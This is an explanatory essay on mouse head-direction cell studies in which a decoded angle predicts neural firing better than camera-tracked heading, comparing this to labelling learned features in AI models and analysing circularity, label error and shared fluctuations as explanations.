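# When a decoded variable predicts activity better than its ground-truth label: head-direction neurons and learned features in AI models

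## What are a label, a decoded variable and a learned feature?

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. Neuroscientists treat them as an internal compass. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2018), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, computed an angle from the firing of these cells in mice, without using any record of the mice's behavior. The angle stayed close to the heading that a camera had recorded, but it predicted the cells' firing better than the recorded heading did, which is odd if the cells represent heading.

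Heading is the *label*, the named quantity that a researcher assigns to a neuron or another internal part of a system. The camera measures heading from outside, and that measurement is the *tracked heading*. The angle is a *decoded variable*, a value computed from the internal activity. When the tracked heading and the angle disagree, the camera may have measured the heading badly, the camera may have been right and the mouse's brain may have held a wrong value, or the cells may encode some other quantity that is usually close to heading. Researchers who study AI models also attach labels to internal parts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "gender bias". A mismatch there has the same possible explanations, but researchers usually have nothing like a camera to check against.

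### Head-direction cells and the ring

James Ranck discovered head-direction cells in 1984 in the rat's postsubiculum, a region next to the hippocampus. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) described them in detail in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*. They recorded 239 cells while rats foraged for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across, and classed 61 as head-direction cells. Each of these cells fired fastest when the rat's head pointed in a single preferred direction. Its firing rate fell roughly linearly on either side of that direction, and was almost zero outside a range of about 90 degrees. Peak rates varied from 5 to 115 spikes per second. The rat's location had very little effect on firing.

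A cell's *tuning curve* is the graph of its firing rate against heading. To draw one, Taube and colleagues divided the circle into bins, counted the spikes in each bin, and divided by the time the head had spent there. Without the division, cells would seem to fire faster in the directions the rat faced most often. They calculated heading from two small lights on the rat's head, one above the nose and one 8 cm behind it, which a camera located 60 times a second. The resolution was 3.67 degrees at best, and 7.34 degrees when the rat tilted its head by 60 degrees. So the label contains measurement error, which blurs the tuning curve.

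A tuning curve describes one cell. To describe many cells at once, we can list their firing rates at a given moment and treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Twenty cells give a point in a twenty-dimensional space. Rybakken and colleagues sampled the rates every 25.6 milliseconds, so half an hour of recording gives about 70,000 points.

Suppose now that the rates depend on nothing except an angle $\theta$. The point is then

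$$(f_1(\theta), f_2(\theta), \ldots, f_N(\theta)),$$

where $f_i$ is the tuning curve of cell $i$. A small turn of the head changes every rate a little, so the point moves a little. A full turn brings every rate back to its starting value, so the path closes. And if the preferred directions cover the whole circle, no two headings produce the same list of rates, so the path never crosses itself. A closed path without crossings is a ring, however crumpled, and noise in the firing only thickens it. The argument doesn't need tidy tuning curves. Some fast-spiking cells in the postsubiculum have curves with several peaks, and *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that heading can still be decoded accurately from their joint activity.

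A ring in the data shows that some circular variable organises the activity, but that variable need not be heading. The phase of a regular rhythm would also trace a ring.

The standard explanation for why a brain would keep its activity on such a ring is the *ring attractor* model. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues described an early version in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*. The cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, with each cell exciting its neighbours and inhibiting distant cells. If the connections are strong enough, the network has only one kind of stable state, a single cluster of active cells (the "bump") with all the others nearly silent. When the animal turns right, signals from the balance organs of the inner ear add excitation just to the right of the bump, and the bump moves that way, faster for faster turns. If these signals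 have the right strength, the bump keeps pace with the head, even in the dark.

The bump never tracks heading perfectly, so small errors add up, and the model relies on visual landmarks to correct them. The bump's position gives the model an *internal estimate* of heading, which is a value that the system holds for a quantity in the world and that may be wrong. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates disturbances that push the activity off the ring, which deform the pattern, from disturbances that push it along the ring, which move the pattern but leave it intact. *Drift* is movement along the ring away from the actual heading. Because the pattern stays intact, a drift of 30 degrees can't be detected from the neurons alone.

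The available recordings are consistent with the model. According to Skaggs and colleagues, whenever experimenters recorded two head-direction cells together, anything that shifted the alignment of one shifted the other by the same amount. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes a fruit fly network with both the connections and the moving bump that the model requires, but notes that nobody had yet been able to measure the connections between head-direction cells in mammals.

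### Encoding, decoding and measures of fit

An *encoding model* predicts activity from a variable, and a *decoding model* computes a variable from activity. A tuning curve is a small encoding model: put in a heading, get out an expected firing rate. (In machine learning "encoder" and "decoder" usually name two halves of a network, an unrelated usage that will come up again below.)

A supervised decoder learns from labels. One common kind starts from tuning curves fitted to the tracked heading, then picks the heading that best accounts for the spikes at each moment. An unsupervised decoder doesn't use the labels. It finds the ring in the cloud of points and assigns each point an angle based on its position on the ring. The zero point of that angle is arbitrary, so Rybakken and colleagues had to rotate their decoded variable to match the tracked heading before comparing the two.

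Decoding a category from neural activity does not by itself show that the neurons represent that category. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) write, "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". They consider a decoder that distinguishes a photograph of a cat from a photograph of a dog. It would work on activity from the retina, because any two pictures affect the retina differently, but nobody would conclude that the retina has a category for cats. Testing the decoder on new cats and dogs supports a stronger claim, but the decoder might still be relying only on the shape of the ears.

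The head-direction puzzle depends on comparing encoding models of the same cells to see which of two candidate variables predicts their firing better. Four measures of fit matter for this comparison.

*Information rate* tells how much a cell's firing narrows down the value of a variable. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, gave the usual formula,

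$$I = \int \lambda(x)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(x)}{\bar\lambda}\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the mean firing rate when the variable has the value $x$, $\bar\lambda$ is the overall mean rate, and $p(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. Take a cell that fires 10 spikes per second on the left half of a platform and none on the right, in a rat that spends half its time on each side. One spike rules out half the platform, which is one bit. The cell averages 5 spikes per second, so it conveys 5 bits per second. Dividing the rate per second by the mean firing rate gives the information per spike. By the same reckoning a cell that fired evenly over one quarter of the circle of headings, and nowhere else, would convey two bits per spike.

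A cell's information rate about a variable can be positive merely because that variable is correlated with another one the cell encodes. Skaggs and colleagues measured a cell in the hippocampus that conveyed 2.40 bits per second about the rat's location and 0.48 about its head direction. The two variables together gave 2.53, hardly more than location alone, so they concluded that the cell had no detectable directional tuning. Short recordings can also make a cell look informative by chance. The usual control is to shift the spike train in time relative to the behaviour, many times, and measure how much apparent information remains.

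*Log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the spikes that occurred; higher is better. Rybakken and colleagues used the Poisson version, in which a model that expects $H$ spikes in a time bin scores $-H + y\log H - \log y!$ when $y$ spikes arrive. If one spike arrives, a model that expected 0.5 spikes scores −1.19 and a model that expected 0.1 scores −2.40, so the first model gave the event more than three times the probability that the second did. If no spikes arrive, the first model scores −0.5 and the second scores better, at −0.1. The difference in scores, summed over thousands of bins, shows which variable predicts the firing better, and the running difference shows when.

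*Explained deviance* rescales log-likelihood to make it easier to read. It is the share of the possible improvement over a constant firing rate that a model achieves, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means the model predicts every count exactly. It is one of several scores called pseudo-$R^2$. *Variance explained* is the counterpart for continuous quantities such as smoothed rates. It is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the total squared variation around the mean.

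A flexible model can score well on any of these by fitting noise, so its scores are trustworthy only on data that wasn't used to fit it.

### Activations, probes and learned features

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called *activations*. Like firing rates, activations form a point in a space with one axis per unit, but researchers can read every unit exactly.

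A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations held information about properties such as sentence length and syntactic category (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a probe is a supervised decoding model. It therefore has the same weaknesses as other decoding models, and may rely on something that merely correlates with the label. The paper also describes encoding models as "comparatively absent" from research on AI models. That matters here because comparing how well two variables predict the same activity requires an encoding model.

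A probe can only look for what its trainer thought of. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without labels. It rests on the working assumption that a model's activations are sums of directions, each scaled by how strongly some pattern is present in the input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, set out the usual construction. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

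$$\hat h = b + Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the learned directions (the "dictionary") and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$, plus a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, so that a few directions account for each activation.

Nothing in that training refers to a concept. Each direction, with its coefficient, is a *learned feature*, and it has no name at first. A person, or more often another language model, then looks at inputs on which the coefficient is high and writes a short description of what they have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this description as a hypothesis, which seems right. The procedure resembles unsupervised decoding in the mouse, where researchers decoded an angle first and named it "head direction" afterwards. But the mouse's heading has a value in degrees at every moment, whereas a label such as "flattery"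 has no measured value until somebody reads and judges the passages.

People use the word "feature" for both the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the thing inside the model, and its *content*, which is what that thing stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows this distinction from philosophy. A learned feature is a vehicle, and its label is a guess about the content.

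### What "this feature is concept X" could mean

Someone who labels a learned feature in a coding model "this code contains a bug" might mean that the feature is active when the code contains a bug (the presence reading). They might mean that the feature carries the model's own estimate of whether there is a bug, right or wrong (the estimate reading). Or they might mean that the model uses the feature as a bug signal, so that switching it on makes the model look for an error (the use reading).

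The readings treat mistakes differently. If the feature is active on correct code, that is evidence against the label under the presence reading. Under the estimate reading, the label could still be right, because the model's estimate may have been wrong. This makes the estimate reading more charitable but also harder to refute, because its defender can attribute any counterexample to an error by the model. Testing it requires independent evidence of what the model estimated.

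Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability* why the presence reading cannot account for misrepresentation. Under the loosest notion of representation, an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, but their internal states depend on its position as reliably as anyone else's. The loose notion also lets one state represent several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture.

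Harding proposed stricter criteria for representation in language models in 2023. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information for its task, so that removing it makes performance worse. Misrepresentation must also be possible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines this last criterion by an intervention in which copying the relevant activity from one input into another makes the model predictably more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general, and that misrepresentation needn't be a criterion. It may not need to be part of a definition, but without some allowance for error, we couldn't say that a compass has drifted, only that it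 correlates with heading a bit less than it used to.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels of claim, from "some decoder does better with the activations than without them" up to "the account predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to", and warns that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply a claim at another. Researchers may be able to decode a feature's value without knowing which direction carries it, or identify that direction without knowing how the network uses it.

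Head-direction cells got their name because they fit the presence reading well enough for most purposes. If a decoded angle predicts their activity better than the tracked heading does, that counts somewhat against the presence reading. The estimate reading would predict this result if the animal's internal compass drifts, but the result could also arise if the cells followed a closely related quantity or if the camera were slightly inaccurate.

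## What did the head-direction studies do, and what did they find?

Two teams decoded an angle from the same set of mouse recordings. Their methods differ a good deal, but both found that the decoded angle predicts the cells' firing better than the tracked heading does.

### The recordings

A laboratory at New York University made the recordings to find out whether head-direction cells stay coordinated during sleep. CRCNS's *th-1 data description* (2015), the guide to the shared files, lists 42 sessions from seven mice, which foraged in a 53 by 46 cm box. The electrodes picked up 720 neurons in the anterior thalamus and 357 in the postsubiculum. The thalamic head-direction cells were probably in the anterodorsal nucleus, which sends a heading signal to the postsubiculum. Only three mice had recordings from both areas.

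The laboratory counted 242 head-direction cells in the thalamus and 111 in the postsubiculum. The thalamic cells had peak firing rates almost three times as high as those of the postsubicular cells, and conveyed more information about heading (1.44 bits per spike, compared with 1.11).

The tracked heading comes from two lights on the mouse's head. If the camera missed either light, the file has no heading for that moment. The camera took a frame every 33 milliseconds (30 per second), but the file has a heading every 25.6 milliseconds, so some headings must be interpolated.

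### From spikes to a ring

Researchers usually find out what a neuron encodes by listing candidate variables, fitting an encoding model for each, and keeping the best. This method can't identify a variable that nobody listed. *Shape of neural state space*, a set of slides on this line of work, gives an example from the parietal cortex, where 40.3% of the cells matched none of the postures and movements on the researchers' list. Rybakken and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need such a list.

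They first discarded neurons that fired less than once every 20 seconds. They then turned each remaining neuron's spikes into a smooth firing rate by replacing every spike with a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of one second and adding up the curves. They rescaled each neuron's rate to between 0 and 1 so that fast-firing neurons would not dominate. They sampled these rates to get the cloud of points.

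Rybakken and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. They kept the first six directions and dropped the rest as mostly noise. Keeping too few can make a ring cross itself, as the shadow of a bent wire loop can, and those crossings create false holes. They assumed that six dimensions were enough for a shape this simple.

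The cloud was still too large and too noisy, so the researchers dropped successive points that lay very close together and picked 100 of the remainder. They moved these in 60 small steps towards the denser parts of the cloud while making them repel one another. They then searched for a ring in these 100 points rather than in the tens of thousands in the recording.

A finite set of points has no holes until we join the points. We choose a distance $\epsilon$, draw an edge between any two points at most $\epsilon$ apart, and fill in a triangle wherever three points all have edges between them. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have no edges between them when $\epsilon$ is below 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, the four sides appear and enclose a hole. At $\epsilon = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the diagonals appear and the triangles fill the hole.

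Persistent cohomology follows every hole in this way as $\epsilon$ grows, and records the values at which it appears and disappears. Noise also makes holes, but these usually close quickly. Rybakken and colleagues chose the hole that lasted over the longest range of $\epsilon$ in each recording. It stood out clearly in some recordings, but they found it hard to tell from noise in others. This rule will pick a hole even if the cloud contains no real ring, so in the doubtful recordings the hole alone is weak evidence of a ring.

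### From a hole to an angle

Knowing that the cloud has a hole isn't enough to locate a particular point on the ring. Homology, the more common tool, describes a hole by a loop of edges around it, whereas cohomology uses numbers attached to the edges, which we can turn into an angle for each point.

A square has corners A, B, C and D, in order, and we choose a scale at which only its four sides exist. We give each side a whole number $\alpha$, the number of full turns we make by moving along it. If $\alpha$ is 0 for AB, BC and CD, and 1 for DA, a trip around the square makes one full turn.

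These numbers can't be differences in height between the corners, because height differences around a closed loop add up to zero, and these numbers add up to 1. The total can be nonzero only because the hole is open. The turns along the three sides of a filled triangle must add up to zero, since a loop around it can shrink to a point. If the diagonal AC were present and both triangles were filled, the turns around the whole square would also have to add up to zero.

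Mathematicians call edge numbers that obey the triangle condition *cocycles*, and edge numbers that come from heights *coboundaries*. A one-dimensional cohomology class is a family of cocycles that differ only by coboundaries. When the edge numbers are whole numbers, each class corresponds to one way of winding the shape around a circle. Two windings count as the same if one can be continuously deformed into the other.

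For our square, the simplest such map puts all four corners at angle 0 and wraps the side DA once around the circle. This has the right winding but is useless for decoding, because every corner gets the same angle. We can spread the corners out by choosing a height $f$ for each one. That changes how much of the turn each side covers, but never the total. The standard method picks the heights that minimise

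$$\sum_{ab}\bigl(\alpha(ab)+f(b)-f(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all edges. For the square, the heights 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ do this. Each side then covers a quarter turn, including DA, where $1 + 0 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$. Reading the heights as fractions of a turn puts the corners at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The same calculation works for 100 points in six dimensions.

It works badly, however, when the points are spread unevenly. Suppose that the data are dense along three sides of the square, so that each of these counts nine times in the sum, and the fourth counts once. The minimum now gives each dense side 30 degrees and the sparse side 270. When Rybakken and colleagues ran into this problem, they gave each edge a weight,

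$$w(ab)=\frac{l(ab)}{d(a,b)^2},$$

where $d$ is the edge's length and $l$ counts how many of a chosen set of short loops pass through it. An edge that forms the only bridge across a sparse stretch lies on every loop, so it gets a large weight and stops stretching. They call the fix heuristic. Any stretching that remains would make the decoded angle run ahead of the heading in some directions and behind it in others, even in a mouse whose cells followed heading perfectly.

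They used the edges present at a scale nine-tenths of the way through the hole's range (about 1.37 for the square), because scales near the end had given better angles in practice. They then gave each point in the full cloud the angle of the nearest of the 100 points.

They ran the procedure twice. In the first pass, they used a smoothing width of one second, which hid fast rhythms that could have produced their own ring, such as the tendency of some cells to fire at a particular phase of the brain's theta wave. They then computed each neuron's information rate about the decoded angle and kept the neurons above 0.2. The second pass used only these neurons and a smoothing width of 250 milliseconds, which gave a finer angle. They did not use the tracked heading to choose the neurons, but choosing them by their information about the decoded angle gives that angle some advantage in a later comparison.

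### Ninety moments of disagreement

The comparison with the camera was originally a check that the method had found the expected variable. The slides list the decoded angle's better fit under "Unexpected benefit", next to a question mark. The detailed results come from one session of one mouse, labelled mouse28-140313, in which the electrodes recorded 62 neurons.

For each neuron, Rybakken and colleagues fitted two encoding models of the same form, one using the decoded angle and one using the tracked heading. They divided the circle into ten sectors of 36 degrees and wrote the expected spike count in each 25.6-millisecond step as

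$$H(t)=\sum_{j=0}^{9}\beta_j X_j(t)+h,$$

where $X_j(t)$ is 1 if the angle is in sector $j$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $h$ and the $\beta_j$ are numbers fitted to the data. This is a tuning curve with ten flat steps. At every time step they subtracted the log-likelihood of the tracked-heading model from that of the decoded-angle model, then added up the differences over neurons. Where the sum exceeded 1, they spoke of a "moment of drift". A sum of 1 means that the decoded angle made the observed spikes about 2.7 times as probable as the tracked heading did.

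They found 90 such moments, scattered through the session and lasting 2.01 seconds on average. That comes to about three minutes, or a tenth of the session.

The ten-step curve makes the test rather insensitive to small errors. If two angles differ by 5 degrees, they fall in the same 36-degree sector about six times out of seven, and the two models then make nearly the same prediction, differing only because each has its own fitted numbers. Ordinary camera imprecision therefore seems unlikely to cause a disagreement that lasts two seconds, though a larger tracking fault could.

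The name "moment of drift" also implies a cause. The test picks out any time when the decoded angle fits better than the tracked heading, which would include a moment when the camera confused a light with a reflection. Rybakken and colleagues don't report how often the tracked heading fit better by the same margin. They also fitted and scored these two models on the same data.

The information rates support the same conclusion. A fixed delay between the firing and the head's movement would lower the information rate calculated from the tracked heading, so the researchers shifted the tracked heading in time and recalculated each cell's rate at every lag. The unshifted decoded angle still conveyed more information than the tracked heading did at its best lag, so a constant delay can't account for the whole gap.

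The best lags are less clear, because the figure's caption contradicts itself. It first gives the peaks of the average curves as 95 milliseconds for the thalamus and 40 for the postsubiculum, but the next sentence, on the cell-by-cell comparison, swaps the two values. If only the wording is wrong, the result is unaffected. If the analysis itself swapped the lags, the cell-by-cell comparison put the tracked heading at a disadvantage, but the average curves would not change, because they cover all the lags. In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Rybakken and colleagues repeat that the decoded values convey more information, but they don't mention lags.

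### Where the mouse was, and how fast it ran

During the moments of drift, the gap between the decoded angle and the tracked heading hardly depended on the mouse's speed. The decoded angle was slightly clockwise of the tracked heading when the mouse was slow and slightly counterclockwise when it was fast. The mouse's location seemed to matter more. When Rybakken and colleagues drew both angles as arrows at the mouse's location, the decoded angle was clockwise of the tracked heading in some parts of the box and counterclockwise in others.

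They take this as evidence against purely random drift, which would not favour one part of the box, and suggest that the surroundings sometimes distort the internal heading. They also say the cells may follow something close to head direction, such as the direction of gaze, of the body or of attention. Tracking error may also contribute, they add, because the tracking relied on a single camera and two lights.

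The map of arrows doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A single camera can also make errors that depend on place, for instance if perspective skews the line between the two lights near the walls. Gaze could depend on place too, if the mouse tends to look at the same object from different corners. The pattern is less certain than it looks, because the arrows come from only 90 moments, those within a moment are nearly identical, and the paper gives no statistical test of the pattern.

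The team then tested whether the decoded angle left anything in the activity unexplained. They subtracted the model's expected count from each neuron's spike count at every time step and ran the procedure again on the remainder. They found no further ring, but the remaining activity varied more along one direction than it did in 100 control versions, in which they shifted each neuron's remaining activity in time by a random amount of up to about 2.5 seconds.

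Running speed and the speed of head turns both correlated with this direction. To choose between them, Rybakken and colleagues fitted encoding models to every recorded neuron in all the mice, this time with five-fold cross-validation, which scores each model on the fifth of the data it wasn't fitted to. Running speed predicted the activity of most neurons better than turning speed did. When the model included the decoded angle, running speed and turning speed, the activity left unexplained looked closer to random. So a circular variable can fit the population well without being the only thing the population encodes.

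### A curve through the same ring

Another team independently analyzed the same recordings. They used topology only to establish that the cloud was a ring, then fitted a closed curve to it to get an angle. They used only thalamic cells and included all of them in a session, whether or not they were tuned to head direction.

They smoothed the spikes with a width of 100 milliseconds and took square roots of the rates, because the noise in spike counts grows with the rate and the square root evens it out. They then reduced the cloud of points to a few dimensions, usually three, using Isomap, a method that preserves distances measured along the cloud. They placed about a dozen knots in the reduced cloud, joined them into a loop with straight segments, and moved the knots to minimise the product of the loop's length and the total distance from the points to the loop. Including the length discourages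 a loop that bends to reach every noisy point. Finally, they assigned each moment of activity the angle of the nearest place on the loop.

They measured the angle by distance along the loop, so a quarter of its length counted as 90 degrees. This method would give inaccurate angles if some turns of the head changed the activity much more than others of the same size. But the resulting angle closely matched the tracked heading, which suggests that equal turns of the head cover about equal lengths of the loop.

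Decoding worked well enough for detailed analysis in three of the seven mice. For these, the team measured how much of the variance in each cell's spike counts each of the two angles explained. They fitted the loop and the tuning curves to 80% of the data and scored them on the other 20%. They used two noise models, a Poisson model and an "overdispersed" model that allows spike counts to vary more than Poisson counts do. They then counted the cells that each angle explained better and calculated how unlikely that count would be if each cell had an independent 50% chance of being better explained by either angle.

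| Mouse | Cells | P, Poisson model | P, overdispersed model | Split of cells that gives the overdispersed P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37 | below 0.0001 | 0.047 | 25 to 12 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 8 to 2 |
| 28 | 22 | below 0.0001 | 0.017 | 17 to 5 |

The last column is calculated from the P values. For mouse 25, the difference was not significant under either model, but with ten cells the test could reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only if nine or more fell on the same side, so this result provides little evidence either way. The small P values for the other two mice also need some caution, because the cells in a mouse are not independent. They share the same decoded angle and the same camera, so a stretch of bad tracking would count against the tracked heading in many cells at once.

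A further analysis measured how the cells vary together. Two cells with similar preferred directions become more and less active together as the head turns. Subtracting each cell's expected activity at the current angle should remove this shared variation. In mouse 28, subtracting the activity expected from the tracked heading left a covariance matrix 25% as large as the original, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Using the decoded angle instead left one about 6% as large. We would expect this difference if the cells follow a common angle that sometimes differs from the tracked heading. But the decoded angle is computed from those same cells, so it also captures some of any other variation they share, and part of the drop from 25% to 6% could come from the decoding itself.

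The team also trained a supervised decoder on the tracked heading. The angle from the loop matched this decoder's output more closely than it matched the tracked heading. The decoder reproduced the departures from tracked heading even though it was trained on that heading, so they are not an artifact of fitting a loop to the point cloud. But both decoders used the same spikes, so noise in those spikes could have caused the same errors in both.

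The decoded angle moved without the head most clearly during sleep. In rapid eye movement sleep, thalamic activity stayed on essentially the same ring as in waking, while the decoded angle wandered at random. In mouse 28, it typically moved about 60 degrees in a second. The ring evidently persists without input from the outside world. But a waking mouse can use landmarks and balance signals to correct its sense of direction, so we can't infer from the wandering in sleep how far that sense drifts when the mouse is awake.

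The team offered three possible reasons for the mismatch during waking: the mouse's own estimate of its heading may be wrong, the cells may represent a past or future heading, or the measurement may be wrong. They did not mention gaze or attention.

### One set of mice, two methods

Both teams drew their most detailed comparison from the same session with mouse 28, so a fault in that session's tracking would have misled both. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of extracting an angle, but not that it would hold in other animals.

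The two studies probably differ on what else the cells encode because of their choice of brain areas. The team that fitted the loop found no further variable detectable above the noise in the thalamus of awake animals. In the postsubiculum, they found extra structure related to head velocity and behavioural state. They suggested that the speed signal in the other study came from cells outside the thalamus.

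The two studies differ less in time resolution than they appear to. Rybakken and colleagues computed an angle every 25.6 milliseconds, but they used firing rates smoothed over 250 milliseconds, so neighbouring values share most of their spikes. The other team smoothed over 100 milliseconds, which blurs the signal less. Neither method could follow a very brief departure from heading, but the two-second moments are long enough for both.

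*Tracking the Fidelity of Internal Neural Representations with Error-In-Variables Regression* (Garon, Keeley and Williams, 2026) extends the finding to other recordings. It fits a model in which the internal heading can differ from the measured one. Across 13 sessions from five mice, this model predicted thalamic firing better than the measured heading did.

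## Could the decoded variable win only because it came from the same activity?

Researchers compute a decoded angle from the same spikes they use to score it, which alone could make it fit better than the heading tracked by camera. Errors in the tracked heading could have the same effect, and so could fluctuations that many neurons share. A small linear model is enough to work out how much each of the three can contribute.

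### Three ways to beat a label

Suppose that the activity of neuron $i$ at some moment is

$$x_i = s + e_i,$$

where $s$ is a signal that every neuron follows and $e_i$ is private noise, independent from one neuron to the next. Both have variance 1, so each neuron's activity has variance 2. To keep the algebra short, $s$ is an ordinary number rather than an angle, and the decoder simply averages the neurons. With the best straight-line fit, a predictor $p$ explains this share of a neuron's variance:

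$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,p)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

A perfect label equals $s$. Its variance and its covariance with $x_i$ are both 1, so it explains $1/(2\times1)=0.5$ of the variance of $x_i$. The other half is private noise, which no outside measurement could predict.

Circularity is easiest to see when there is no signal at all. Let $N$ neurons be pure noise, $x_i=e_i$, and let the decoded variable be their mean, $m$. Neuron $i$ contributes one part in $N$ to that mean, so their covariance is $1/N$. The variance of the mean is also $1/N$. Therefore

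$$R^2=\frac{(1/N)^2}{1\times 1/N}=\frac1N.$$

When 20 neurons share no signal, the decoded variable, which is their mean, still explains 5% of each neuron's variance. Testing on a new stretch of the recording doesn't remove this effect, because the mean at each moment still includes the neuron being predicted. When the shared signal is added back, the mean explains $(1+1/20)/2=0.525$ of each neuron's variance, while the true signal explains 0.5.

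To fix this, we can use a *held-out unit test*, leaving the predicted neuron out when we compute the decoded variable. In the pure-noise case, the explained share drops to zero. With the signal present, the mean of 20 other neurons has variance $1+1/20=1.05$ and explains $1/(2\times1.05)=0.476$ of the predicted neuron's variance, slightly less than the 0.5 explained by a perfect label, as expected.

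Real labels contain errors, though. If the label is $s+u$, where the error $u$ has variance 0.25, it explains only

$$\frac{1}{2\times1.25}=0.40.$$

The mean of 20 other neurons still explains 0.476 of the held-out neuron's variance. Averaging reduces the variance of their private noise to 0.05, well below the label's 0.25, and five other neurons would be enough to beat this label. So a decoded variable can beat the label in a held-out unit test even when the neurons follow heading perfectly and the only error is in the camera's measurement.

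Now let the label be perfect again, but add a shared fluctuation $c$ with variance 0.25, so that $x_i=s+c+e_i$. It might be a change in arousal that makes every neuron fire a bit more. The label explains $1/2.25=0.444$. The mean of 20 other neurons contains $c$ as well, and explains

$$\frac{(1+0.25)^2}{2.25\times(1+0.25+0.05)}=0.534.$$

Leaving the neuron out makes no difference to this problem, because the other neurons carry the same fluctuation.

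| Situation | Label | Mean of 20 neurons, including the predicted one | Mean of 20 other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Perfect label, private noise only | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.476 |
| Label error of variance 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.476 |
| Perfect label, shared fluctuation of variance 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.578 | 0.534 |

The algebra for the shared fluctuation also applies if the animal's internal estimate of heading is $s+c$, where $c$ is the animal's own error, and every neuron follows that estimate. In this model, then, if the decoded variable predicts a held-out unit better than the measured heading does, the cause could be either an error in the internal heading or a fluctuation unrelated to heading. In a ring of head-direction cells, the pattern of firing can help distinguish the two. Drift in the internal heading raises the firing of cells on one side of the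 bump and lowers it on the other, which moves the activity along the ring, whereas arousal would tend to raise the firing of all the active cells together, which moves the activity off the ring.

### What the head-direction studies held out

Rybakken and colleagues fitted and scored their two models on the same data. Their 2018 preprint describes no held-out neurons for that comparison, and neither does the abstract of the 2019 journal version. The decoded variable's reported advantage may therefore come partly from its having been decoded from the same activity it was used to predict.

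Suppose a mouse faces north-east, and by chance a few cells that prefer east fire extra spikes. These spikes shift the decoded angle on the ring towards east. The encoding model based on that angle then predicts more spikes from the east-preferring cells. Its fit improves, but the improvement is circular because the same spikes moved the angle. The result looks as if the cells represented the mouse's heading more accurately than the camera measured it.

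Smoothing weakens this effect when the noise is fast. If a neuron's noise is independent from one time step to the next, the spikes in any one step make up only a small part of its smoothed rate. For steps of length $\Delta$ and a smoothing width of $\sigma$, the circular share in the pure-noise example falls from $1/N$ to about

$$\frac1N\times\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

With steps of 25.6 milliseconds and a width of 250 milliseconds, the second factor is about 0.06, so 20 neurons would give 0.3% instead of 5%. But smoothing does little to reduce private noise that lasts for seconds, such as a slow change in one cell's excitability. Such noise could matter here because the moments of drift lasted two seconds on average.

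Smoothing also means the decoded angle uses spikes from just before and after each moment. If the cells respond to heading averaged over a short period, a smoothed angle can capture that average, but a single camera reading can't at any lag. Rybakken and colleagues' test of different lags therefore accounts for a fixed delay but not for this averaging.

The team that fitted a loop to the thalamic activity tested on held-out time periods, but their account of the method doesn't describe leaving out the predicted cell. The angle at each test moment was therefore presumably still computed partly from that cell's own spikes. With their narrower smoothing and counts in 100-millisecond bins, a bit more than half of the circular share remains. The team scored 22 cells in mouse 28. If that many cells contributed equally to the angle, the remaining share would be between 2% and 3% of each cell's noise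 variance.

Their significance test counted only which angle did better for each cell, not by how much, so even a small advantage in every cell could be enough to produce a split of 17 to 5.

The covariance analysis is less vulnerable to this problem. The 25% that the tracked heading left unexplained was calculated without the decoded angle, so circularity can't have inflated it. Private noise probably accounts for little of it either, because a decoded angle mostly fails to remove private noise, and the decoded angle left only 6% unexplained. So the cells in mouse 28 seem to have varied together in a way that the tracked heading didn't explain. Label error, drift and shared fluctuation remain possible explanations.

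The same team generated artificial spikes from model cells that shared only the decoded angle. Each cell had its own noise, as variable as in the real data. The artificial cloud of points closely matched the real one. A large shared fluctuation that pushed the population's activity off the ring would have made the real cloud thicker than the artificial one. This check could not detect shared fluctuation along the ring, because the artificial cells followed the decoded angle, including any such fluctuation in it.

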